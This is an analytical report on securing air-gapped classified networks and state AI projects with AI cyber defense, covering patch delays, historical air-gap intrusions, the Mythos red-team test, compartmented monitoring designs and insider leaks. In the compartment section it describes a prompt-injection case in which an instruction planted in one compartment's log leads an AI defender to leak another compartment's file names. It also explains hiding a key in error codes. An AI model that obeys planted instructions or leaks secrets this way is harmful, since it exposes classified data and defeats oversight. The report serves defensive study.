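When commercial software crashes, it often sends its maker a report automatically. The report may include a copy of the computer's memory at the time, which on a classified machine could contain part of a secret document, a password or an encryption key. Even a plain log shows machine names, user names and software versions, which would help an attacker plan an intrusion. Failure reports from an AI defender would be worse still, because they would normally include the classified logs that the model had been reading, to explain why its answer was wrong.

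An inward diode can't carry any of this out. A two-way guard could, but someone has to decide whether each report is safe to release. A reviewer can read a one-page message but not gigabytes of raw memory. Automatic searches for classification labels and forbidden words don't help much, because memory contents usually have no labels.

An intruder could also hide secrets in reports that look harmless. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, fits into 32 one-byte error codes. A very slow outbound link would protect the largest secrets, since a terabyte of model weights would take about 25 years to send at 10 kilobits per second, but it wouldn't protect a key or a short description of a training method.

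Vendors can work around some of this by trying to reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy of the system or by sending cleared engineers to work inside. A guard could also release a fixed list of error codes at a limited rate. With each option, the vendor gets less information than it would from ordinary customers, or gets it more slowly. A defensive model that keeps missing a particular attack on a classified network may still miss it in the next version, because its developer never sees the failures.

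### Patching against faster attackers

CSIS warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. A recent case is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind as many as 70 percent of websites. The flaws let an attacker run code without a password on almost any server that used PHP. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August 2026 with help from an OpenAI model, and that Google's Wiz team later found both independently, also using AI.

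The companies kept the flaws quiet until patches were ready because current models can write attacks for new flaws so quickly, as Krazit (2026) explained in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. The flaws did not stay completely secret. Many sites went offline before the patches came out on October 21, and the EU's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organizations to take systems down. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on October 17 and that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. A week after the release, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers were using the flaws, with 24 firewalls compromised and targets in four countries.

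This shows that AI can help find serious flaws in old software and that attackers can exploit such flaws within days. It doesn't show that AI wrote the attacks, and leaked details may explain the early attempts. Calif said its own knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

Agencies rarely publish how quickly they patch classified networks, so it is hard to compare them directly with connected ones. On connected systems, emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, according to Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). But not everyone patches this fast, and Arghire notes that many internet servers still run outdated versions of PHP.

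An isolated laboratory also has to wait for the next transfer. If staff carry updates in once a month, a patch is delayed by 15 days on average and 30 at worst, plus any time spent testing it inside. Weekly transfers cut the average to three and a half days. In the PHP case, even with weekly transfers, the patches could have arrived after mass attacks had begun.

The number of patches adds to the problem. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times. But of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, only 1,363 were known to have been used in attacks. An isolated project could bring in patches for those first, perhaps with help from the planned federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The list of flaws known to have been used will always be incomplete,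 though, because an attacker saving a flaw for a classified target would try to keep it secret.

### The NSA outage and the cost of haste

Patches can cause damage, and they can be incomplete. Itzchakov said that emergency patches often skip the full testing cycle, although they change components that everything else depends on. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers released patches in November for seven more critical flaws, including one that their October patches had only partly fixed. An isolated network that had just brought in the October version would have had to repeat the import.

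The same month, the NSA had intermittent outages on NSANet, the network its employees use to exchange classified information. When the outages began on November 17, 2026, the agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and closed the campus to most employees by the evening. The network was working again the next day, but leaders still limited how many people arrived at once because logging in put the most strain on it, a source told Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

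The disruption to the NSA's internal network lasted three days and also affected NSA Georgia, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed PHP patches, after which some systems failed to restart properly. Multiple sources also blamed the patches, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

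It isn't clear that the NSA was in a hurry. Its statement described "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational, and Matishak's sources also said that intelligence work continued. Officials haven't said which PHP flaws the agency was patching or whether AI had found them. If they were the October flaws, the patching came almost four weeks after the release, and the outage would be an example of slow patching as well as patching that went wrong. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which organizations race to patch flaws that AI has found and cause new faults. But the government found no sign that the NSA's outage was connected to that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere.

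How long to test a patch depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose five days of testing would cut the chance of a three-day outage from 5 percent to 1 percent. That prevents an average of 0.12 days of lost work. If an intrusion would set the project back 100 days, the testing is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through the flaw during those five days is below 0.12 percent. For a public web server in the week of the PHP patches, the chance would have been far higher. For an isolated laboratory, it might well be lower, and the laboratory could reasonably test for longer. These numbers are invented, but a project could estimate its own.

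Engineers have an extra reason to be cautious about patching a cluster that is training a large model, because restarting its machines may interrupt the run. They can save the model's progress and patch a few machines at a time, but they can't easily do this with software that every machine shares.

### The attacker has to cross too

The PHP attack worked by sending a request to a web server over the internet. A server on an air-gapped network could have the same flaw, but nobody outside could send it the request. An attacker would first need to infect a disk, tamper with a vendor's update or recruit someone inside. Each of these is slower and riskier than scanning the internet, and better AI helps less with some of them than with writing the attack.

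Malware that gets into an isolated network can't contact its operator or query a frontier model outside, so the attacker has to plan the malware's actions in advance or build a small model into it. An AI project might be an exception, because an intruder could try to use its powerful chips and any capable models it has.

Patching slowly is therefore less risky on an isolated network than on a public website. But attackers can learn from published patches which flaws to look for, and an attacker who knows that a laboratory updates monthly can prepare to exploit the flaws it hasn't yet fixed. An insider doesn't have to cross the air gap. A saboteur also has less need to get data out than a spy does, because corrupting a training run doesn't require sending anything back.

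More frequent updates create more chances for something malicious to get in. Moving from monthly to weekly transfers raises the number of crossings from 12 a year to 52. A strictly filtered threat feed sent through a diode adds little risk, so the project could run it continuously. Patches and weights carry more risk because a guard has to pass them whole, and a tampered defensive model would have permission to read the network's logs and perhaps to disconnect its machines.

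## How isolated government networks have been breached

Attackers have been getting into isolated networks since at least 2008, so a project inside one may still need fast AI defense. The best-known public cases involve a military command, a nuclear plant and an embassy.

### From agent.btz to GoldenJackal

In 2008, someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop on the network of US Central Command, which directs American military operations in the Middle East. The drive carried agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). The worm spread unnoticed to other military networks, some of them classified, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to a conference talk by Guri, an Israeli researcher who studies attacks on isolated computers.

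The Pentagon responded by banning USB drives for more than a year. Such a ban closes the attacker's route, but it also stops staff from using the drives to carry in patches and threat data. A network with no diode or guard would have to choose between risking infection and going without those updates. The Pentagon hasn't published what, if anything, the worm took. Some experts blame Turla, a group linked to Russian intelligence, but the Slovak security company ESET (2021) noted that others aren't convinced.

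Stuxnet, a worm built for sabotage, entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on a USB device and destroyed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, according to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*. Outside estimates put the losses at about 1,000 centrifuges. Most observers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

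Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the failures looked like ordinary breakdowns. It carried its own instructions, so it didn't need to contact anyone. Researchers discovered it only after it had spread to computers far from Natanz. Someone who wanted to spoil a rival's training runs could also try to make the sabotage look like ordinary failures.

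GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. It attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and a European government organization from May 2022 to March 2024, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. At the embassy, malware detected USB drives and used them to carry programs to isolated machines, where another tool collected files for the attackers.

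For the later campaign, the group wrote a new set of tools and had some infected machines collect files, others pass on commands and others send the files out, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). A defender who found one of these machines would have seen only part of the operation.

More recently, in December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered tools that it attributes with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by the North Korean government. The tools use removable drives to carry commands into isolated networks and data out, according to Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*. APT37 is evidently still investing in this method, but Park names no isolated network that the group entered. The bait was a North Korean newspaper article translated into Arabic, which seems an unlikely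 way to reach the staff of a guarded laboratory.

In the older cases, the intruders had plenty of time.

| Case | First known activity | Discovery or first public account | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | 2008 | Late 2008 | Unclear, because the date of entry isn't public |
| Stuxnet, main version | Mid-2009 | June 2010 | About 1 year |
| GoldenJackal, embassy | 2019 | October 2024 | About 5 years |
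| GoldenJackal, European organization | May 2022 | October 2024 | About 2 years and 5 months |

The gaps for GoldenJackal are measured up to ESET's publication, but the victims may have noticed sooner. The gap for Stuxnet could be longer, because the security company Symantec traced an early version to 2007. These intrusions were so slow that a detection tool arriving six months late could still have caught either one in progress, provided it could recognize it. A late tool would be less useful against an intruder who needed only a few hours.

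### What 17 toolkits had in common

In 2021 ESET compared all the publicly known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over about 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers and moved data on USB drives. More than three-quarters broke in or spread using malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a newly inserted drive.

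Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in shortcut file handling over the previous decade. An isolated network that installed those patches late would have stayed vulnerable to an attack method that defenders elsewhere already knew about.

Researchers have shown that malware can also send data across an air gap by sound, heat, light or electromagnetic signals, and Guri has developed many of these techniques. ESET found no confirmed case of their use in a real attack and recommends that defenders first block the methods attackers are known to use.

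Most of the toolkits let the attacker work remotely. The attacker first infected a computer with an internet connection, often through an ordinary malicious email, and malware on that computer then infected any drive that staff plugged in. A few toolkits used no connected computer, which suggests that the attacker had a helper on site. About half could only send stolen data out, so the attacker could not give the malware new commands or update it.

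Besides controlling USB drives, a project can promptly patch the Windows machines that handle transfers. It should also monitor the internet-connected computers on which staff prepare files, because most of these attacks began there. An up-to-date AI defender is also easiest to use on those computers, since nobody has to carry the model or its threat data across the boundary.

The clusters that train large models mostly run Linux, so the known toolkits would threaten the office computers around a cluster more than the cluster itself. A state that wanted to damage the cluster could still write malware for Linux.

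ESET also found that every toolkit was for some form of espionage, and at least one was also for sabotage. This is weak evidence of how common sabotage is, because ESET would have excluded any malware that lacked a hidden channel for sending data back to the attacker, even if it did damage.

All the attackers were advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that can pursue one target for months or years, usually for a government. Dark Reading links some of the toolkits to groups in China and South Korea, and one to the Equation Group, which is probably part of the NSA or close to it. ESET thought it quite unusual that GoldenJackal had managed to build two separate toolsets in five years, which suggests how much effort this takes.

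### Intrusions that nobody has found

ESET's count of 17 toolkits includes only those that somebody had discovered. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send automatically from customers' computers. Air-gapped computers send no such reports, which ESET calls "a significant blind spot". Several of the toolkits were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

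Some intrusions are also much easier to discover than others. A worm that spreads widely will probably reach a computer that researchers can examine, but malware written for a single laboratory and carried in by an insider may never do so. Governments keep some of the intrusions they find secret. The 17 toolkits may therefore have USB drives and Windows in common because attackers prefer them, or because researchers are better at catching attacks that use them.

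Three of the toolkits give a rough idea of how much researchers miss. ESET knew about them only from Vault 7, the CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. According to the documents, the tools were in operation at some point between 2013 and 2016, but ESET never found a sample of any of them in the wild. If researchers had an even chance of catching each tool, they would miss all three only one time in eight. Three tools from one skilled agency are too few to establish the detection rate, but they suggest that it is low.

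There would have been 34 such toolkits by 2021 if researchers had discovered half of them, or 170 if they had discovered a tenth. Nobody knows how many attempts failed either, so the public cases can't show what share of attacks isolation stops.

### The Mythos test on classified systems

In 2026, US agencies deliberately attacked some of their own classified systems with a frontier model. This became public on June 11, when Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, and used it to argue for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. CSIS repeated a similar claim.

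After The Economist quoted Warner, some social media users took the remark to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defense editor, then posted a correction, described in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, and that the agency had used Mythos in a red-team test of its internal networks. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi also wrote that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted quoting Warner without caveats.

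On June 23 an official gave a more limited account, reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, the company's early-access program for selected organizations. Mythos identified some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

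The accounts agree that the test took place and that Mythos quickly found weaknesses. Nobody claims an outside attacker broke in. The evidence for the test and its findings is thin, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the Associated Press relied on a single unnamed official, who could be the same person who spoke to Joshi.

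Warner's claim that Mythos broke into "almost all" classified systems remains disputed. The agencies haven't published how many systems they tested, how serious the flaws were or whether they have fixed them. It is also unclear how much skilled human testers contributed. The phrase "internal networks" suggests the testers began with access, which would have let them skip the hardest part of a real attack.

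Even if Warner was right, the test wouldn't show that Mythos can cross an air gap. Testers with direct access can try one idea after another and see each result at once. A remote attacker who depended on USB drives would have to wait for someone to carry each command in and each result out. If a drive made one round trip a week, ten exchanges would take ten weeks. To work in hours rather than weeks, an intruder would need a capable model already inside the network, or a person inside who could operate one.

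Other models might have found the same flaws. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, the Associated Press reported. If they are right, limiting access to Mythos would not protect a classified network for long. However, the UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web.

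The test was also an early use of AI cyber defense on classified systems. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, and the agencies were using a frontier model to look for flaws within about ten weeks. A typical authorization to operate (ATO) takes far longer, at 6 to 18 months, although a short exercise probably needs less approval than a tool that stays on the network. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later in June under government restrictions, which the Commerce Department lifted on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

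### Fewer attackers, weaker software

One reading of these cases is that isolation removes most attackers. Only advanced groups are known to have built toolkits for crossing an air gap, and ESET's count averages about one new toolkit a year. Public web servers faced mass attacks within days of the PHP flaws becoming known in October 2026. Even if researchers had missed nine toolkits out of ten, an isolated network would still face far fewer attackers than a public website.

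Isolation may let weak software stay in use. Administrators who think nobody can reach a machine have less reason to patch it, and they get less warning of its flaws because fewer people attack it. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, said that air-gapping gives extra protection but doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

The NSA's PHP-related outage somewhat supports this reading, because it suggests that a highly classified network can depend on the same software as ordinary websites. The NSA (2026) had publicly recommended critical PHP patches on October 21, almost four weeks earlier, but the outage doesn't prove that it had neglected its own software.

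The Mythos test seems to support the second reading more strongly, but it lacks a comparison with unclassified systems. Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If Mythos finds flaws quickly almost everywhere, finding them on classified networks doesn't show that isolation made the software worse. The agencies could test this by running the same model for the same time on similar classified and unclassified systems and comparing the flaws it finds.

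Both readings could be true. Isolation works best against criminals and less skilled hackers, but a state AI project has most to fear from rival states, which are the most able to cross an air gap. Suppose a rival state can always reach a connected network but has a 10 percent chance a year of getting into an isolated one. Suppose also that once inside, it succeeds 90 percent of the time against slow defenses and 10 percent of the time against fast AI defenses. These invented numbers give the following yearly chances of a successful attack.

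| Network | Slow defense | Fast AI defense |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | 90% | 10% |
| Isolated | 9% | 1% |

In this example, the isolated project with slow defenses is about as safe as the connected one with fast AI defenses. Fast AI defenses cut the risk by 80 percentage points on the connected network but only 8 on the isolated one. They would be equally valuable to both projects if a successful attack on the isolated one did ten times as much damage, which is possible for a program with national secrets and few backups.

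The result depends heavily on the 10 percent chance of getting in, which is the hardest number to estimate because many intrusions may remain undiscovered. If the true figure were 50 percent, fast AI defense would cut the isolated project's risk from 45 percent to 5 percent.

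## Need-to-know rules and a defender that must see everything

Under need-to-know rules, people can see a secret only if they have a clearance and need the secret for their work. An AI defender that followed the same rules would see only part of a network, while an intruder with the right stolen passwords could move through all of it.

### How compartments divide a network and its logs

A compartment or special access program may have its own computers, or it may share a network with others and use access lists to keep unapproved users out. Its logs can reveal its purpose because they may contain file names, search terms and the names of everyone who works there.

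*Collection and Sharing of Audit Data* (2011), a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence agencies to mark audit logs at the right classification and show them only to staff who need them. The agencies must also share logs with one another where this is lawful and appropriate, because their networks are so closely connected that a risk one agency accepts affects all the others.

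When a log identifies a person, agencies may share only as much as the inquiry requires. An agency therefore has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for, and the grounds for suspicion may be in logs it hasn't seen.

A state AI project might keep its training data, training code, computing cluster, model weights and test results in separate compartments. If an intruder stole an administrator's password and used it in all five, each compartment's security officer would see one oddity: a login at 2 a.m., someone opening a file untouched for months, a cluster job restarting, someone copying an old version of the weights, or a test running twice. Each would have an innocent explanation, such as an administrator working late.

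### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose each of these oddities appears in 80 percent of weeks with an intrusion and 20 percent of weeks without one, making it four times as likely in a week with an intrusion. Investigating would interrupt training, so the project's alarm goes off only when the evidence is at least 500 times as likely with an intrusion as without one.

No single compartment's evidence comes close to the ratio of 500 needed for an alarm. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, a defender that sees them all can multiply their ratios of 4 to get 1,024, which is enough. A defender without access to the fifth compartment would get only 256 and raise no alarm.

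The last column below assumes that an intrusion occurs in one week out of 1,000.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| One compartment | 4 | 0.4% |
| Four compartments, independent | 256 | 20% |
| Five compartments, independent | 1,024 | 51% |
| Five compartments, with a possible shared cause | About 32 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold in each compartment wouldn't solve the problem. If every compartment raised an alarm on its own evidence, at least one would raise a false alarm in 67 percent of weeks without an intrusion. A pooled alarm that required all five oddities in the same week would be false only about once in 60 years. It would still miss a lot, because all five would appear in the same week only about a third of the time during an intrusion.

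On a real network, the evidence often isn't independent. A routine software update, for example, might cause all five oddities at once in 1 percent of weeks. This would hardly change the ratio for a single compartment, but it would cut the combined ratio from 1,024 to about 32, as in the table's last row. The defender might mistake one harmless update for five separate warnings unless it could also see the update schedule and discount those weeks.

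Linking logs can also strengthen the evidence. If one account logged in at two distant buildings within a minute, neither building's log would look odd on its own, but together they would strongly suggest a stolen password.

### What a central defender could give away

An AI that reads every compartment would be an obvious target, since an intruder who controlled it wouldn't have to break into the compartments one by one. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares government files for AI systems, described a similar danger if every analyst's AI assistant knew all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

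Planted instructions could also cause an AI to leak secrets between compartments. Someone might plant an instruction in one compartment's log to include another compartment's file names in the AI's next report, and an AI that could read both compartments and write to the first might comply.

The AI's memory is also a risk. According to German, systems for classified work often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. But a defender that kept nothing between sessions couldn't connect a strange login on Monday with strange copying on Friday. It has to keep some record, which attackers would want to steal.

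The AI's output may also have to be classified. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the intelligence agencies, requires each agency's chief AI officer to judge whether an AI could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output normally takes the highest classification and most restrictive markings of all that data.

In the example, even a message telling a technician to disconnect a machine could carry the markings of all five compartments, and a technician approved for only one of them would not be allowed to read it. The directive lets staff apply lower markings when established classification guidance supports them, so a project could agree in advance on a short alert that gives only a machine's number and an action. A human would probably need to review anything longer, because details that are harmless separately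 can reveal a secret in combination, and officials may classify the combination higher than any of its parts.

AI might speed up the marking. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that helps with classification decisions (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The trial was to begin within six months. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that automation could reduce mislabeling but might also make mistakes faster. A labeling mistake could lead a central defender to send one compartment's secrets to staff in another.

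### Why a fine-tuned model counts as classified

A project could teach a defender what is normal on its network by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on the project's own logs. This changes the model's weights, which nobody can read to check for secrets, and someone might later extract parts of the logs by asking the model the right question. The safe course is to protect the weights as carefully as the logs.

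Under ODNI's directive, an AI that could reveal classified data must also stay on computers approved for that data, even if the original model was free for anyone to download. The developer can't take the fine-tuned version back to an ordinary office to repair it. When a better model comes out, the project has to bring it in and repeat the fine-tuning inside.

Compartments multiply this work. A project with five compartments would need 31 versions of a model to fine-tune one for every possible combination of approvals. It would probably need far fewer in practice, but each would still take chips and testing.

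The Pentagon planned in 2026 to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data in accredited data centers, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, models could read such data but not be trained on it. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if everyone in the department used the same trained model, staff might learn things from it that they weren't cleared to know, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

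The alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the weights unchanged and connects the model to a separate library of documents or logs. The system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. One set of weights could then serve all five compartments, each with its own library, and the project could switch to a new model without further training.

Retrieval doesn't settle classification, though, because ODNI's rule covers all the data an AI has been exposed to, not just its training data. The chief AI officer would still have to judge whether anything remained in the system's memory, temporary files or saved answers.

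### Four ways to organize the monitoring

A project could choose one of four basic designs or combine them. The approvals in the table follow from ODNI's directive and the ordinary authorization to operate (ATO). A special access program may add its own.

| Design | What it sees | What a break-in would expose | Who would have to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defender per compartment | Everything in one compartment | That compartment's secrets | The compartment's owner and its authorizing official |
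| Shared alerts | Full logs locally, but only alerts centrally | At the center, which compartments had problems and when | The same people, plus someone to approve the release of alerts |
| Pooled metadata | Who did what, when and on which machine, but not file contents | Who works in each compartment and when they are busy | Every compartment's owner, plus an authorizing official for the central store |
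| Central defender | Logs and contents in every compartment | Potentially every compartment's secrets | Every compartment's owner, plus an authorizing official who can accept the combined risk |

In the intelligence agencies, the chief AI officer would also have to judge what the AI could reveal under each of the four designs, and a classification authority would have to decide how to mark its output.

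Separate defenders fit the existing rules best, but they would miss the intrusion in the example. Shared alerts would also miss it if each compartment reported only what passed its own threshold, because none would have anything that did. The compartments could instead send a score every week, however low, and the center could multiply the scores. But the center couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a software update had caused all five scores.

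Pooled metadata would let the center check whether the same account appeared in all five compartments, or whether every oddity began just after an update. To reduce the exposure, each compartment could replace names with codes before sending its logs, using the same code for the same person everywhere. Investigators would look up the name only after an alarm. This protection is imperfect because someone who knew a few people's working hours could probably identify their codes.

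A central defender can also understand changes to a file's contents. It could notice that someone had changed a line of training code to skip certain data, while metadata would show only that an authorized person had edited the file. This is a strong argument for the design in projects where sabotage is a concern.

Access rules for AI agents are easiest when the AI works for one person. In the retrieval systems German describes, an analyst who covers Iraq can search only documents about Iraq, so the AI can't answer questions about secret sources in China. The AI in effect has the same permissions as its user. A defender that monitors the network on its own has no user whose permissions it can share, and it has to look for things nobody has asked about.

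The project would have to give the defender permissions of its own. The project could run a separate copy of the model in each compartment and let the copies send only fixed-format scores to a central system. After an alarm, a compartment's owner could let a copy from another compartment read its files for an hour. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these limits, because a model that has read a planted instruction can't be trusted to follow them.

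Officials would want to red-team such a powerful tool, and testers in the intelligence agencies would need their chief AI officer's approval before attacking it. Updates could also be slow, because ODNI's directive requires at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to an AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. A defender that could disconnect machines in several agencies might well fall under this rule.

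Sharing a defender between agencies also raises a legal question. Interim guidance from the Intelligence Community (2024) does not authorize an agency to share a model with another agency if the model has been fine-tuned on or connected to information the first agency collected. Any proposal to do so needs separate legal and policy review. The guidance is mainly about Americans' personal information in intelligence, so it's unclear whether it would apply to a network's own security logs. The NSA couldn't simply take over the defense of other agencies' systems, because its power to examine them is limited.

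### What the Snowden and Teixeira leaks revealed

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had broad technical access to classified networks because their jobs were to keep those networks running. A central AI defender would need at least as much access.

Snowden was a contractor and systems administrator at the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads in July 2012, using two common tools that were on the network for legitimate work. He wrote simple scripts to collect numbered web pages, searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials. He removed more than 1.5 million documents and gave some to journalists in 2013.

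The warning signs had innocent explanations or were in different places. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive held far more data than most and asked him about it, but his answer fitted his job. His former employer, the CIA, had made an entry in the shared clearance database that later led the CIA to refuse him access. The NSA missed this entry when it hired him as a contractor because it had checked the database about three weeks too early.

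The committee thought that automatic detection of bulk downloading, a ban on removable media for staff who didn't need it, and a two-person rule for transfers would have greatly reduced the theft or stopped it. Its recommendations call for both closer monitoring and tighter access. The Intercept's *Newly declassified House intel report on Snowden is rifled with obvious falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions, including its claim that workplace quarrels mattered more to him than conscience. The committee didn't interview him, but a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General also put the theft at about 1.5 million documents.

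That audit examined seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had planned after the leak and found that the agency had at least partly implemented four. Three years after the leak, the NSA still had not reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorized to transfer data, and it had not fully deployed the technology to monitor privileged users. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

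Teixeira was a junior IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He maintained computers connected to JWICS, a network for compartmented Top Secret intelligence, and could read the intelligence on it. Investigators believe he began posting secrets on Discord, a chat service, in about February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

His colleagues had noticed four incidents, according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). In the summer of 2022 he viewed intelligence he didn't need, and in September he copied some onto a sticky note. In October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and in January he was reading intelligence again after two orders to stop. Supervisors wrote memos about three of the incidents but gave security officials a much milder account. The inspector general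 found that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew, and that proper reports could have shortened the leak by several months.

The Air Force already had an office to combine such warnings. It was supposed to collect computer logs, personnel records, police information and commanders' reports, but it depended on people to send them. An AI that read only network logs would have missed the sticky note and the briefing.

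An AI defender might have noticed the printing. Teixeira took documents home to photograph them, and the night shift could print large numbers of documents unsupervised because the unit had no controls to monitor print jobs. ODNI's 2011 standard already required agencies to log printing.

Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people and announced that it would enforce need to know more strictly. Many people in Teixeira's unit had assumed that anyone with access to JWICS could read whatever they found there. The inspector general also faulted the unit for encouraging IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings, which told them more than they needed to know for their work.

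By March 2026, ODNI was promoting "zero trust", in which a network checks every request instead of trusting users who are already inside, and had expanded the search for intruders across the intelligence agencies' networks. It was also writing a policy framework to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The official who described this work did not say whether the searches cross compartments.

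The two leaks are better evidence for pooling metadata than for letting an AI read everything. The size of Snowden's downloads, his use of other people's credentials and Teixeira's reading and printing could all have shown up in logs without anyone examining the documents. Both cases also show the danger of letting someone who maintains a network read all its contents, and an AI defender with that access would pose the same danger if an attacker took it over. But both men took documents, often in bulk. Metadata might not reveal sabotage, which could require changing only a few lines of code in a file the saboteur was authorized to edit.

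## How vendor terms, model safeguards and government bans limit access

A project that has settled who may read its logs may still be unable to obtain a strong model to analyze them. The vendor may offer its best model only to selected customers, the model's safeguards may block security work, or the government may ban the vendor. American defenders ran into all three restrictions in 2026.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

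Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The company thought the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and feared attackers would misuse it. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud providers, so the operator of an air-gapped network would have needed a separate agreement to install the weights.

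The NSA was using Mythos in April, and a Commerce Department center was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, banks and power plants, didn't have it, although Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, had slowed the agency down.

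A government ban may also have contributed. In February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, then told staff to block the company's tools with firewalls, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The White House budget office was examining Mythos in April but wasn't giving agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

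CISA had full access to Mythos Preview by June, about two months after the announcement. The White House still hadn't given the agency clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Paubox, citing Reuters, reports that a CISA team has since searched federal code with Mythos and found many flaws.

The limited release gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Classified networks that use the partners' commercial products also benefit once the fixes reach them.

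Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After it added about 150 organizations in June, about 200 had access to Mythos, or at most one in a thousand of those that might need it.

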